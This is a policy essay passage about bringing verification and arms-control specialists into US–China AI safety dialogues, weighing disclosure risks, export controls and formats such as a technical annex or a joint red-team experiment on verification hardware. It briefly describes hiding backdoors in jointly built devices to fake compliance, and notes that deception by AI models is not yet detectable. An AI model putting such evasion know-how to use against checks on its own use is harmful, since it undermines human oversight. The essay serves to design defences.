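The Princeton group could publish its method for inspecting warheads without telling anyone how to build one. A hardware security engineer at an AI dialogue would often find this harder. Explaining why inspectors shouldn't trust a particular chip can mean explaining how to break into it, and banks, cloud companies and governments may rely on the same chip.

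### What they can safely discuss

In *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss at low risk. They worried that participants might teach a rival how to build more capable AI systems with military uses, or reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. Participants can reveal this by accident. If several Americans keep returning to AI-enabled cyberattacks, their Chinese colleagues may conclude that an unreleased American model has become good at them.

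The paper does not include treaty verification in its list of lower-risk topics. The closest entries are an international body modelled on the IAEA and the details of what complying with a red line means. But the paper doesn't describe verification as dangerous, and it was published four months before the Venice meeting put the topic on the agenda.

They do offer a test for measures against the spread of AI capabilities, and it works for verification too. Participants should discuss a measure only if knowing its details doesn't make it easier to bypass. A well-designed gateway for a data centre should pass, because cryptographers have held since the 1880s that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An unpublished flaw in a chip already on sale would fail, and details of how a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a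 trained model, might fail too.

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors are more encouraging in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They compared joint work on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and model evaluations. For each, they asked whether cooperation would speed up AI development generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. They judged verification research and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. Their main reason is that verification mostly confirms an existing claim, such as how much computation a training run used, and this rarely makes a model more capable.

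The other two risks are more serious for verification. Engineers who develop a hardware mechanism together may need detailed knowledge of each other's chips, and inspectors who count chips may see a data centre's security measures. One partner could also hide a backdoor in a jointly built device and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and his co-authors suggest building devices that don't depend on the AI chip's design, and developing them openly with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

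Their rating covers a broad category that includes watermarks for AI-generated images and mathematical proofs about software. Verifying how a rival uses its chips comes much closer to hardware secrets, so the rating is probably too favourable for that task. But Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and two Safe AI Forum staff members co-wrote the paper. People this close to IDAIS have recommended verification as a subject for cooperation, so fear of disclosure is unlikely to be the main reason IDAIS statements contain so little about it.

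Simple devices are the safest to discuss first. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how its first permissive action links worked. These locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon. Explaining an optical splitter on a data cable would be about as harmless.

Hidden data centres are a much harder subject. *How to Catch a GPU* uses 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, as the size at which outsiders can detect a facility. That figure comes from a single study of public information, and the paper notes that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Anyone who knows the agencies' real limit can't tell a rival, because the rival could then build just below it. Participants in a dialogue would have to work with public estimates and accept that some people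 in the room may have better ones.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that openly published research could help people evade restrictions, but argues that detailed proposals make discussion of agreements more concrete.

### Export rules, clearances and employers

Under American export rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign visitor counts as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Published information is exempt, so a cryptographer who presents a published paper runs little risk. A chip designer who answers a follow-up question about an unpublished circuit may need a licence. Bucknall and his co-authors add that academics may have to check their collaborators against sanctions lists.

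These rules matter most for the Chinese engineers a convener would most want to meet. Huawei designs some of China's leading AI chips and has been on an American trade blacklist since 2019. It still takes part in international work on AI safety, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names a Huawei employee alongside researchers from Fudan and Zhejiang universities. American rules also let companies share some technology with Huawei while they develop technical standards, so a standards body might be a practical place for part of the work. Countries already use standards bodies to agree on common security requirements for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own designs private.

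The restrictions now extend to AI models. The US government used export law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Asia Society. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) notes press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its own advanced models. A joint test would be easier to arrange with an older model that anyone can download.

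Security clearances rule out another group, the people who run classified tests of AI models. Asia Society reports that since April 2024, American nuclear weapons laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. These testers can't describe their results to a Chinese colleague, and they generally have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts. Retired negotiators and inspectors have more freedom, because the treaties and procedures they worked with are mostly public.

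Employers may also object. Guest and Williams note that AI developers may worry about staff revealing what the company has achieved internally. A chip company would presumably not want an employee to discuss a product's weaknesses in front of competitors. Organisers could keep some participants' names confidential, and Guest and colleagues suggest publishing only the names of those who benefit from the publicity.

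Many employees seem to want this work done. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, more than 1,000 people at AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international development of tools for pacing automated AI development. But it is harder for employees to get a week's leave to explain such tools in Beijing than to sign a letter.

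### The supply of specialists

The two workshops of 2026 suggest that the United States and Britain have a small but growing pool of specialists, though probably only a few dozen of them work mainly on agreements between states. The incident channel that the United States and China are planning may need some of the same people.

The Berkeley workshop participants' conclusion that mainland China has almost no community working on treaty verification for AI still seems broadly right in November 2026. Interest has grown. Dong Ting has argued publicly for verifiable safety, and scholars at Fudan University met the Safe AI Forum in March to compare Chinese and US rules for advanced AI and discuss international coordination, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). But when Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, lists the subjects of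 recent unofficial talks in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, the list ranges from loss of control to terminology and doesn't mention verification. No mainland group appears to have published a design for verifying an AI agreement. The lack of publications is weak evidence about state institutes, which could be working on a design without publishing it.

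China has people with the right skills in neighbouring fields. In 2004 and 2005 the cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun, now at Tsinghua, and her colleagues found serious weaknesses in two widely used hash functions, the kind of tool that most AI verification designs rely on. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how Chinese nuclear officials work alongside IAEA inspectors, although China opens only some of its civilian sites to them. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, China also led a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international body that inspects for chemical weapons. The workshop gave Chinese arms control officials a reason to think about AI, but not about how to verify limits on it.

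A convener might need only five or six verification and arms control specialists from each country. The specialists would have to learn about AI, and their institutions would have to allow them to do so.

China Focus observes that Western researchers sometimes wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the government's. The question matters less for verification than for most subjects. If a Chinese engineer opens a sealed device without leaving a mark, the device has failed, no matter who paid the engineer. Close ties to the state may even help, because Beijing is more likely to believe its own specialists.

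Neutral AI specialists are scarce. Apart from the United States and China, India is the only one of the ten countries publishing the most AI research that is not a clear American ally, according to Guest and colleagues. Former IAEA inspectors come from a much wider range of countries.

### Four formats

| Format | For | Against | Tried for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists sign the statement | They can correct a sentence during drafting | They are outnumbered, and employers may object | Only with people who had done related technical work earlier in their careers |
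| A technical annex written afterwards | The statement stays short, and the writers have months | The signatories may ignore it | Researchers have drafted treaties, but no dialogue has published a joint annex |
| A standing joint working group | Members can build trust and return to hard problems | It needs years of funding and the same few people | For AI and security in general, but apparently not for verification |
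| A joint experiment | Both sides see the same evidence | Export rules apply, and attackers may hide what they find | Allies have tested models together, but rivals have not tested verification methods |

Adding signatories is the easiest change, since IDAIS already invites people from outside computer science. A single engineer among 30 participants would probably achieve little, and if that engineer were American, any proposal would look American. Two or three engineers from each country would have a better chance.

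An annex would require less work from everyone. The scientists could sign a page on what states should limit, while a few specialists spent several months writing ten pages on how to verify those limits and signed only those pages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how detailed such a text can be. It has the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, while a joint technical body gives both of them everything it learns. It also borrows a rule from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, under which each party may watch the other by satellite and promises not to interfere with the other's satellites. But this draft comes from researchers at one American institute, and Chinese officials would have more reason to read a text that Chinese specialists had helped to write.

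An annex could also cover what *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out: how Washington and Beijing would verify each other's domestic enforcement, what should happen after a violation, and the legal and commercial obstacles. According to the paper, those obstacles may matter sooner than technical ones.

Standing groups have lasted in related fields. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held twelve rounds, and its glossary, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, gives American and Chinese definitions side by side, according to China Focus. The group took nearly five years to publish the glossary, so a verification protocol is unlikely within months. CISS also ran four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, described in its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the eighth meeting of another dialogue, in Beijing, former officials,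 academics and industry experts discussed semiconductors off the record and still agreed on a text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

A shared profession can help such a group. Guest and colleagues cite the suggestion that Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock in a larger meeting because they share the experience of life on board. Engineers who have spent years attacking the same kinds of chip may find it just as easy to talk to each other.

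The group wouldn't have to publish anything. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who took part in several unofficial AI discussions in China in the summer of 2026, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Governments can use such talks too. After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial meetings to float ideas for resuming them, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. But secrecy prevents independent engineers from looking for mistakes.

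A joint experiment would produce the strongest evidence. As in the nuclear test measurements of 1988, each side would see the other's method at work, but this time each would also try to defeat it. An American team could build a small gateway from ordinary parts and hand it to a Chinese team for three months. The Chinese engineers, with full access to the device, would act as a dishonest host and try to smuggle out data or forge records. Then the teams would swap roles. A laboratory in a third country could hold the equipment and publish the results.

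Nobody appears to have done this for AI. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, but their countries are allies, and they were evaluating a model's behaviour. American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated on related technology in the 1990s, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and tracking nuclear material. The programme ended soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Engineers who joined an AI experiment would risk similar accusations, even if they shared nothing secret.

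The experiment also gives each team a reason to hide the flaws it finds, since its government could use them once an agreement is in force. Rewards for outside hackers would reduce this problem, because a secret flaw is less valuable if an outsider may find and publish it. They wouldn't remove it, because governments can spend far more on an attack than any prize is worth.

The annex is probably the best first step. It needs the fewest people and no licences for hardware, and its writers would soon discover which of their disagreements an experiment could settle.

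### What specialists could cost a dialogue

Specialists may steer the agenda towards what they can measure, and Fujimoto and Benz found that this doesn't yet include harmful behaviour by AI systems. A group with several inspectors might spend its three days on chips and electricity and neglect deception, which may be the greater danger. Similarly, the 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the parties couldn't agree on how to verify them.

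The organisers could keep every red line in the statement and mark the ones that nobody can yet verify. Specialists can also suggest checks that address more of the scientists' concerns. No instrument detects whether a model is deceptive, but inspectors could compare a hash of the model that a developer tested with a hash of the one it is running. If the hashes matched, inspectors would know that the safety tests were run on the model in use, though the tests might still be poor.

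Reaching consensus would also take longer with specialists involved. They disagree about verification hardware, and a facilitator couldn't resolve that in a weekend. The dialogue could issue its statement without waiting for them to agree if the specialists wrote a separate document that recorded their disagreements. Opponents of an arms control agreement might still quote every flaw in verification that the specialists describe, as opponents did during the test ban talks. The specialists could therefore estimate what each flaw would cost to exploit and how likely a cheater would be to get caught.

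The most serious drawback may be lost signatures, since some scientists who endorse verification in general might refuse to endorse foreign inspectors. Letting people sign the statement without the annex solves most of this, although governments could then dismiss the annex as the work of a few technicians. It is unclear how many people would refuse, but the organisers could find out before the next meeting by asking the 58 people who have signed before whether they would sign one sentence about counting AI chips.
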